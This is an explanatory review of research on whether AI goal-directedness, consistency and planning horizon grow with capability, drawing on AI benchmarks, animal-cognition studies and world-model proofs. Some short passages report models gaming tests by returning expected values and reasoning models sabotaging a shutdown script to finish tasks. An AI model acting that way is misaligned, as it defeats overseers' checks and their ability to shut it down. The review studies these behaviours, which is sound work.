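Some newer tests have models work for very long periods instead of rating tasks by how long they take people. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models work without help for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

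MirrorCode is good evidence that models can keep working productively for a long time, at least when they have an existing program to copy. But the target is fixed from the start, so models don't have to decide what is worth building. They can also compare their work with the original as they go, which may let them correct mistakes that would otherwise build up over thousands of steps.

EBR-bench, another Epoch AI test, measures whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they do. People who repeat a game usually learn which early moves cause trouble later, and this is one of the main ways they come to plan further ahead. A model that doesn't learn between games can't extend its planning horizon this way. However, EBR-bench doesn't measure foresight within a single game,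 so a model could plan well from the start and still show no improvement.

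## Does goal-directedness grow with capability?

Models have become much better at long tasks, but that doesn't show that they pursue goals more strongly. Half of o1's failures on METR's tasks came from giving up too early, so the model may have had ability it didn't use.

Three properties are easy to confuse. *Task success* is how often a system achieves the intended result. *Goal-directedness* is how much of its ability it uses to pursue that result. *Consistency of goals* is whether it pursues the same ends across situations. A student who works hard towards law one month and medicine the next is goal-directed but not consistent.

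The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might have making paperclips as its only goal. The thesis is about which goals an intelligent system has, not how strongly it pursues them, so it could be true whether very intelligent systems turn out to pursue their goals strongly or weakly.

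Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect goal-directedness to grow with capability. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book, training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the values the tests expected instead of solving the problem, although neither its users nor Anthropic wanted this. The supplement also cites METR's time horizons, on the grounds that longer tasks require more initiative. But time horizons measure task success, and the cheating example involves only one model. Testing the claim requires a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't simply track ability.

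### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using all the ability it shows on smaller tasks. Their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the estimated result of using all its ability. A score of 1 means full use, even if the result is poor.

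In one of their tasks, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error of about 10%. Suppose two blocks are 9.5 and 10 cm tall. After one reading of each, the shorter block will look taller 36% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each cuts this to 13%, so a goal-directed model should keep measuring.

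To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$ for this task, the researchers had each model work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks a model with those errors would choose. For example, two random blocks add up to 15 cm on average. A strong model that could average 17 cm but only builds towers of 16 cm scores 0.5. A weaker model that could average 16 cm and builds towers of 15.9 cm scores 0.9, so it is more goal-directed although its towers are lower.

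Everitt and colleagues also had models divide blocks into two towers of similar height. In a harder version, the models also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting text. A final task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs per setting.

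Most models didn't use their full ability. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure several times, but it went ahead after measuring each block once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its ability allowed.

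The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The ranking didn't follow ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when they also had to choose which towers to build.

This is the most direct evidence that ability and goal-directedness can vary separately, but it covers only eight models and one kind of environment. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to the models behind most current agents. The estimate of ability can also be wrong, because a model that puts little effort into the small tasks will look less able, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is. And a model that measures only once may be pursuing another goal from its training,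 such as keeping answers short.

Many other tests equate goal-directedness with success. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have a goal but fail consistently because it lacks the ability to reach it. The researchers therefore tested an agent's capabilities first, then looked for information about the goal in both its behaviour and its internal activity.

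### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied consistency by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first one.

They then looked for a *utility function*, a set of numbers that ranks all 500 outcomes and predicts the choices. In their version, each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, because a model's choices are partly random. The model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

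$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If $x$'s average is one unit higher and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

The fit improved steadily with scale, measured mostly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

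The larger models also had more similar utilities, probably because their training data overlap. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which is about the goals an intelligent system could have, not the goals that similar training tends to produce.

Consistent choices are weak evidence of goals, though. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Language models could also be consistent without having goals when they are forced to choose. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model without a preference still has to name an option, and may decide by weak associations with the words. It cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues that added a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison.

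Other work they cite also weakens the case. Ajayi and colleagues found that models at every capability level often pick A over B but then fail to pick an improved version of A over B. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fit on seven newer models, and it predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. But the preferences didn't predict how the models behaved on real tasks. The fit's accuracy ranged only from 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 95.6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and a model with only 9 billion parameters reached 93.6%. So the increase in accuracy with scale may have levelled off, at least for choices of this kind.

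### The "hot mess" theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite relationship, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it by surveying 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them together listed 60 entities, including animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five raters ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single, self-consistent set of goals explains their behaviour.

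Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. They also judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the study a pilot, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He suggests that people may find it harder to recognise the goals of intelligent animals. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.

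Even if Sohl-Dickstein is right, a less coherent agent may still get more done. He suggests that effective capability is roughly total capability times the fraction applied coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies 30% of them coherently would then have 30 effective units, compared with 8 for an agent with 10 units that applies 80%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory on AI models' errors. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split the error into two parts:

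$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It would be low for a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal and high for one that fails unpredictably.

On programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Here are three invented models on a task with two tests, averaged over both:

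| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Models A and B make equally many errors, but A always fails in the same way, and error-incoherence distinguishes the two well. Model C is the most reliable of the three but has the highest error-incoherence, because its few failures are random. When a model passes every test at the same rate, its error-incoherence equals that rate, so error-incoherence rises whenever the model improves equally on all tests.

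Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held on science questions, programming and safety questions, for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. They also compared long and short attempts at the same question, because harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning. The long attempts had more error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar.

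Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy MMLU questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, as if they learned the objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

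*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that coherence stayed level or rose with model size in most of the paper's experiments. It also objects that an almost perfect model could score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. A commenter on the post notes that the 2023 survey mixed two questions: whether an entity has one simple goal, and whether its parts work against each other. A thermostat can score higher than Google on the first question without being better organised.

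One of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The defense of the measure in another reply in the same discussion is that companies work to reduce their models' total error, so the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. That is a reasonable question to study, but it differs from whether models become more goal-directed.

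Graham and colleagues identify a more technical problem with the multiple-choice results. For a single question, error-incoherence is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{most common}}}{1-p_{\text{correct}}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of attempts that gave that answer. A model that is right in 8 of 9 attempts scores 1, the maximum, because its most common answer is the correct one. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 attempts scores 0.125. As models improve, the correct answer becomes the most common one on more questions, which pushes the score up even if their answers vary less.

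Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of variation to the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, including how often two attempts at the same question give different answers. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. These results seriously weaken the claim that larger models become less coherent, but they don't show that larger models have more consistent goals. A model that knows the answer will usually repeat it, so much of the fall may come from better knowledge.

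The researchers' own test comes closer to measuring consistency of goals. It has 175 clear questions, many of them about high-stakes advice, values or the model itself. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. This doesn't prove that the models are coherent, because the researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

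They also tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow data. One was trained on harmless-looking biographical facts that together matched Adolf Hitler. It often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler, but was just as likely to name him when the user asked "Who am I?" It scored 95% on school mathematics, against 94% for the original GPT-4.1, so consistency can drop without a loss of math ability. Two other versions, trained on insecure code and on cheating at tasks, were the least consistent, and their math scores fell by 16 and 20 points.

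### Do agents keep to the goals they receive?

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it, which researchers call *goal drift*. It is hard to detect because each step can look sensible. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) notes that many agent systems plan and check whether they have met the goal before they stop, but that such checks may find a deviation only after much of the work is done.

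According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is no standard test for drift. One difficulty is telling drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities after new information. The paper also reports that agents with high success rates may recover poorly when a user changes the objective partway through a task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how even models that usually run a simulated vending-machine business at a profit sometimes derail.

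Persistence is easier to measure when the goal is a number. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents collect a set number of distinct, valid items, which an external program counted. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but at 100 items they succeeded in only 3 of 9 attempts per condition. Collecting the hundredth item takes much the same skill as the tenth, so the result suggests a lack of persistence. But a constant risk of failing on each item would also explain it. If 33% of attempts succeed at 100 items, about 58% should succeed at 50.

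Newer agents are better at resisting direct pressure to abandon their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and recent models mostly kept to that goal under such pressure. But when they continued from a transcript in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and didn't correct course.

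Arike and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They had agents pursue an intermediate goal before returning to the main one, and tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the intermediate phase with a message repeating a single token (a unit of text), the agents drifted little, so distance from the original instruction wasn't enough to cause drift. The agents drifted more when the researchers replaced only the agents' own replies with random repeated sentences. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift largely because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

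An agent that copies the pattern in its transcript can look very goal-directed as long as the pattern serves its goal. The tests with weaker agents' transcripts show that even capable models' persistence depends partly on the context. Better resistance to pressure is still a gain in persistence, but the experiments can't show whether it came from greater general ability or from training models to follow their instructions.

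### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies measure different things, and only some of them measure goal-directedness:

| Study | What it measures | As capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Share of ability used on an assigned goal | No clear trend |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Consistency of choices between described outcomes | Rises |
| Sohl-Dickstein | Raters' impression of how coherent an entity's goals are | Falls |
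| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between attempts | Mixed: falls on easy questions, may rise on hard ones |
| Graham and colleagues, re-measuring MMLU | Variation in answers between attempts | Falls |

A single assistant could produce all of these patterns. It would look coherent in Mazeika and colleagues' test if it ranked outcomes the same way every time, as incoherent as possible on Hägele and colleagues' measure if it answered hard questions correctly in 8 of 9 attempts, and poorly goal-directed in Everitt and colleagues' tasks if it measured each block only once.

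The evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is therefore weaker than the rise in preference consistency suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their example of a model that cheats, was one of the two most goal-directed models in Everitt and colleagues' tests, which fits the claim. But the other was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and neither result shows what caused the model's behaviour.

Behaviour that looks goal-directed may also come from unclear instructions. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

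None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training for effectiveness, because the models also differ in size, data and developer. A better test would apply Everitt and colleagues' measure to the same model before and after such training, particularly training on multi-step tasks, where giving up early reduces the reward. If the score rose by more than the model's gain in ability would explain, that would be good evidence that the training had made it more goal-directed.

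## Do planning horizon and general intelligence come apart in animals?

Most leading AI models come from a few companies that train them in similar ways, so their abilities tend to rise together. Natural selection has shaped animals for very different ways of life, and a species may excel at one task and be poor at most others. Dung expects long-range planning to go with general intelligence. Whether animals support this view depends on what counts as planning, because at least three kinds of behaviour can serve an animal's future needs.

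An *evolved routine* is behaviour that natural selection has favoured because it pays off later, whether or not the animal expects the payoff. *Waiting* means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. *Foresight* means acting now because of a need or an opportunity that the animal expects. Caching (storing food to eat later) can be an evolved routine or foresight, depending on whether the animal adjusts its stores to what it expects to happen.

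### Evolved routines

Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and eat them in winter. Judged by results, they have a planning horizon of months, far longer than the 14 hours apes have managed in tool experiments. But young squirrels start burying nuts before their first winter, so they can't be relying on memories of one. Migrating birds also prepare for conditions months away. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* notes that innate rules for responding to cues can work almost perfectly over such periods, and that the large brain needed for real planning uses a lot of energy. Most animals probably manage well without real planning.

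Squirrels do much worse when they have to change a habit. Evan MacLean led a 2014 study of 36 species in which researchers taught animals to find food under one cup, then moved the food to a cup at the other end of the row. According to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to the original cup. So a species can prepare for needs months away and still fail to change a simple habit within minutes.

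### Acting for a future need

Foresight is hard to test because an animal that seems to prepare for the future may be acting on a present desire. A hungry ape, for example, may pick up a tool only because it associates the tool with food. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) describes the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which holds that only humans can set aside their present drives to consider future ones. If it is true, an animal that has just eaten can't prepare for tomorrow's hunger. Disproving the hypothesis became the usual standard for showing that animals plan.

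Raby and colleagues (2007) tested western scrub-jays, food-caching members of the crow family. In one version, described in *Episodic memory in animals?*, the jays ate peanuts or kibble in a central compartment in the evening and could cache the leftovers in two other compartments. The researchers then put each jay in one of these for the night. The jays learned that one compartment provided peanuts in the morning and the other kibble, and they tended to store each food where breakfast wouldn't include it. In another version, one compartment provided no breakfast, and the jays preferred to cache there.

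The jays were responding to an arrangement that the researchers had invented, so no inherited routine could have prepared them for it. However, a jay might just associate a compartment with hunger and cache more food there. Lind (2018) adds in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that most planning studies in birds have given caching tasks to caching specialists, whose success may come from specialised memory. Canada jays live on stored food through the northern winter, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that they did not show the same preference. Their extensive caching doesn't seem to involve flexible planning for breakfast.

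A stronger test uses *specific satiety*, the loss of appetite for a food after eating a lot of it. An animal that stores a food it doesn't want now but will want later is acting against its present appetite. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays appear to do this. On a related test of future needs, squirrel monkeys succeeded but rats and rhesus macaques failed, even though macaques have much larger brains than squirrel monkeys. Critics argue that such tests don't show human-like foresight, and some results haven't replicated.

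Failing these tests doesn't prove a lack of foresight either. *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* (2021) explains that strong current states, such as thirst, also distort people's predictions of what they will want later.

### Saving tools for later

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed another test, based on an Estonian story. A girl dreams of a pudding she can't eat because she has no spoon, so the next night she puts a spoon under her pillow. In a *spoon test*, an animal must choose a tool in one place to use later in another.

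Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave the test to orangutans and bonobos, and Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave one to ravens, which don't normally use tools. Lind describes both designs:

| | Mulcahy and Call | Kabadayi and Osvath |
|---|---|---|
| Useful object | A tube to insert in a device, or a hook to reach a bottle | A stone to drop in a device, or a bottle cap to trade with a person |
| Practice before the test | At least 11 trials with the tube and 5 with the hook | At least 8 trials with the stone and 35 with the cap |
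| Other objects on offer | Three useless ones | Three useless ones, plus a small piece of food in two experiments |
| Longest delay | 14 hours | 17 hours |

Both apes and ravens chose the useful object more often than chance, and the ravens were nearly perfect in the last two phases. The ravens also chose the tool or the cap over the small food reward.

Suddendorf and Corballis, and later Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017), disputed such evidence. Their main concern is that the useful object may have become attractive in itself through practice, while the other objects had never brought a reward. An animal could then choose correctly without imagining any future use.

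*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers showed children a problem and then offered them two objects of high value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. They might have passed an ordinary spoon test, which offers one attractive object and several dull ones, and so appeared to have foresight.

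### Could associative learning explain the results?

Lind tested this objection with a computer model that learns only from experience. It stores a value $v$ for each action in a given situation and a value $w$ for each situation. After an action leads to a new situation, it updates both:

$$\Delta v = 0.2\,(u' + w' - v), \qquad \Delta w = 0.2\,(u' + w' - w),$$

where $u'$ is the inborn value of the new situation (6 for a good piece of food, 0 for the sight of a device) and $w'$ is its learned value. The model then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^v$.

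Suppose that the model practises taking a tool and using it to get food. On the first trial, the device gains value because food follows it. From the second trial on, taking the tool also gains value, because it leads to the device. If the device starts with a learned value of 0 and every action with a value of 1, the value of taking the tool reaches about 3.85 after ten trials. When the model then has to choose between the tool and three unfamiliar useless objects, the chance that it takes the tool is

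$$\frac{e^{3.85}}{e^{3.85} + 3e^{1}} \approx 0.85,$$

compared with 25% before training. The calculation leaves out the small cost that Lind gives each action, but it shows how a tool can become attractive hours before it is useful. If the model has also handled each useless object five times without reward, as Lind assumed for the ravens, the chance rises to about 92%.

The full simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' better performance, which Lind attributes to their extra practice. The long delays made little difference, because animals retain such learned values for a long time. A raven that picks the right object 17 hours in advance might therefore be relying on what it learned in training. But Lind shows only that associative learning could account for the results, and the simulations did worse than the ravens with the stone.

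Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out this kind of learning with a final experiment, in which apes got food for bringing back the hook without having to use it. Two new apes returned with the hook in only 2 of 16 trials. If past rewards alone made the hook attractive, they should have brought it more often. Lind replies that the link between hook and reward was unclear to the apes here, and that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would bring his model closer to the result.

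Osvath and Kabadayi defended their study by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures outside an animal's current sensory range, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind's model satisfies that definition, though he acknowledges that it can't simulate different outcomes. The disagreement is partly about whether "planning" describes behaviour or the thinking behind it. The distinction matters for planning horizon because an animal relying on learned values can look far ahead only in situations it has practised, while one that imagines outcomes could do so in new ones.

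### Foresight in New Caledonian crows

Boeckle and colleagues, including Taylor and Suddendorf, two critics of the raven study, designed and preregistered a test to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers taught wild-caught New Caledonian crows, which use tools in nature, to operate three devices with a stick, a stone or a hook. They then trained the birds on a fixed sequence. A crow saw a tube with food in it for one minute. Five minutes later, it chose one of five objects in another compartment, and ten minutes after that it got access to the tube.

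In some of these training trials, the tube held meat, so the best choice was the stick. In others, the tube held apple, which the crows like less, and meat was among the five objects, so the best choice was the meat.

In the main test, trials alternated between the other two devices, a platform that needed a stone and a dispenser that needed a hook. The right tool on one trial was therefore the wrong one on the next, and the stick, which had brought the most food during training, was always wrong.

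Four of nine crows learned the training sequence and took the test. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of 10 trials. A crow picking at random among the five objects would get at least 7 right less than 0.1% of the time. A crow that had learned to ignore the apple and the toy ball, and picked at random among the three tools, would do so about 2% of the time.

These results rule out a simple preference for one tool, but perhaps not all associative learning. The crows already knew which tool fitted which device, so they may have remembered the device and picked the tool that went with it, without expecting to return. Boeckle and colleagues think this unlikely because of the gaps between seeing the device, choosing a tool and using it. They also suggest a better control, in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the device, after which a crow that plans should take the apple.

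Two of the successful crows were less than a year old. Children under five have far broader abilities than crows, yet they failed a similar choice between two valuable objects. This suggests that this limited kind of foresight doesn't require high general intelligence. It doesn't show that crows plan better than young children, because the tests differed and the crows needed 20 to 25 training trials to learn the sequence.

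*Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes further evidence suggesting that New Caledonian crows can plan up to three steps ahead. They used one tool to get another, which they then used to get food, although each stage was out of sight of the others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes it as less clear whether these crows are exceptional outside tool use. In woodpecker finches, tool users did no better than non-users on physical puzzles that don't require tools.

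### How long animals will wait

Researchers measure how long an animal will wait by offering it a choice between, for example, two pieces of food now and six pieces later. They lengthen the delay until the animal chooses each option half the time. Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, compared the results for 13 primate species. A combined measure of body weight, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range predicted how long a species would wait. Social group size and brain size relative to body weight did not.

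This is weak evidence about intelligence. Stevens wanted to use absolute brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability, but the four variables had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with each other, so he couldn't separate the effects of brain size and body size. Closely related species also differ in ways that brain size doesn't explain. Marmosets, which chew tree bark and wait for the sap to flow, wait longer in the laboratory than tamarins, which snatch insects. Chimpanzees, which take 21 minutes on average to catch their prey after starting a hunt, wait longer than bonobos, which hunt much less.

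Feeding habits don't fully explain the ability to wait, though. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots, which eat a wide range of foods, did better than specialised macaws.

Suter, Radford and Houston, in *Self-control* (2026), question whether a longer wait shows better self-control at all. An animal that waits too long gains less energy per second than if it had taken the small reward. Their model gives the delay at which both choices are equally good:

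$$D^* = \frac{A h_2 - h_1}{1 - z}, \qquad z = \frac{m\,h_2\,y}{E_2}.$$

Here $A$ is how many times larger the delayed reward is, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the times needed to eat the large and small rewards, $m$ is the energy the animal uses per second at rest, $y$ is the proportional increase in that rate while eating, and $E_2$ is the energy in the small reward. A heavier animal uses more energy, which raises $z$ and makes a longer wait worthwhile. A large species might therefore wait longer because of its metabolism, even if it is no more intelligent.

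The table compares observed waits with the model's predictions, when the small reward contains 1,300 joules and takes 10 seconds to eat, the large one contains three times as much and takes 20 seconds, and eating triples energy use:

| Species | Body weight | Observed wait | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | 0.43 kg | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Common marmoset | 0.32 kg | 14 seconds | 10 seconds |
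| Brown capuchin | 2.9 kg | 22 seconds in one study, 81 in another | 11 seconds |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 7.5 kg | 76 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Bonobo | 39 kg | 74 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 123 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Orangutan | 59 kg | 50 seconds | No limit |
| Lowland gorilla | 121 kg | 44 seconds | No limit |

The model predicts the difference between chimpanzees and small monkeys quite well, but not the long waits of spider monkeys. For orangutans and gorillas, the extra energy spent on eating the small reward exceeds the energy in it, so the model predicts that they will always wait, but the real animals gave up in under a minute. The model's settings partly explain this error, since a gorilla surely eats the same food faster than a marmoset. Suter and colleagues apply the model only up to a chimpanzee's weight.

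The data are also weak. Two studies of brown capuchins found waiting times that differed almost fourfold, and the chimpanzee figure comes from five animals. Metabolism may explain part of the pattern, but it is unclear how much of the rest reflects intelligence.

The link with intelligence is clearer in humans. Stevens notes that people who are more willing to wait for larger rewards tend to score higher on IQ tests, do better academically and have a larger working memory. But this correlation is among individuals of one species and needn't hold between species. People choosing between payments can also compare the amounts and dates explicitly, whereas animals have to learn the delay by waiting through it.

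Animals that few people would call intelligent can also learn to wait. Lind cites studies in which shore crabs and bluegill sunfish learned to reject small prey when larger prey was plentiful.

### Self-control and brain size

MacLean's study tested 567 animals from 36 species on the cup task and on a second task, in which an animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder and has to go round to an open end instead of pushing against the wall. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that performance correlated with absolute brain volume among the primates, but describes the wider claim that brain size predicts cognitive ability as highly controversial.

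Birds are the main problem for that claim. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) found in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* that great tits solved the cylinder problem in 80% of trials, almost as often as crows and apes, although a great tit's brain is 3% the volume of a raven's and 0.1% that of a chimpanzee's.

However, the cylinder problem doesn't require an animal to wait, so success on it is weak evidence about planning horizon. Beran (2015) points out in *The comparative science of "self-control"* that psychologists traditionally defined self-control as choosing a better reward that comes later. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* treats holding back a movement as one of the simpler skills on which such choices depend. An animal could do very well on the cylinder problem and still be unable to wait a minute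 for food.

Even tests of inhibition may not measure one ability. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues looked at whether animals that do well on one such test also do well on others, and found no clear pattern.

### Do animals have a general intelligence?

Whether planning horizon can vary independently of general intelligence in animals also depends on whether animals have a general intelligence. In humans, scores on different mental tests correlate, and a single factor explains about 40% to 50% of the variation. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, several animal studies have reported a similar factor, which explains 30% to 60% of the variation. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that scores also correlate across tests in mice and some birds.

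*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) reached a more sceptical conclusion from 555 correlations between pairs of abilities. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287), so an animal's score on one test typically explains only about 3% of the variation in another.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look. By the formula used earlier for principal components, five tests that all correlate at 0.185 would have a first component that explains

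$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.185}{5} \approx 35\%$$

of the variance. That is inside the range that researchers have taken as evidence of general intelligence, but five unrelated tests would already give 20%. The shared factor may also be smaller than it looks, because several tests in a set may depend on the same skill, such as associative learning.

If abilities in animals are this loosely connected, planning horizon isn't special in coming apart from the others.

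### What animals can tell us about AI

Animals can have long planning horizons without much general intelligence when natural selection favours planning ahead in a particular niche. The closest match among machines is a narrow system with long lookahead, such as a Go program.

Many safety plans would need the opposite combination, broad ability with a short planning horizon, and there is much less evidence for it in animals. Rhesus macaques failed a test of planning for future needs that squirrel monkeys passed, but one failure doesn't establish that a species has a short planning horizon in general.

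We can infer little about language models from either combination, because developers train these models on text about almost every subject, including many human plans, and then on tasks from many fields at once. No animal species evolved under similar conditions.

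## What technical links tie the dimensions together?

Developers train language models so broadly that dimensions which are separate in animals may be linked in AI systems. Some of the proposed links are mathematical, so developers cannot avoid them. Others only make one way of building an agent easier than the alternatives.

### Long and varied goals require a model of the world

A *world model* is whatever information lets a system predict the results of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent must have learned one if it can reach a varied enough set of goals that take many steps.

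The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action has a given result doesn't change over time.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth*, $n$, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to do it. The agent can be imperfect. If its failure rate is $\delta$, its chance of success on every goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

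Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that works out an estimate, $\hat{P}$, just from the agent's choices. The error is at most

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot climbs a slippery ramp on 70% of its attempts. An observer who doesn't know this offers it a choice: turn left and then succeed on at most $k$ of ten attempts, or turn right and then succeed on more than $k$. A competent robot turns right when $k$ is 6, which gives it a 65% chance of meeting the goal, and left when $k$ is 7, which gives it a 62% chance. The observer can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 70%.

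The bound tightens as goals get deeper. For $P=0.7$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 1,001 is at most 0.06.

Purely short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals must come true immediately after its first action, even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the probabilities. Intuitively, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The robot on the ramp revealed the success rate only because its goals covered ten attempts.

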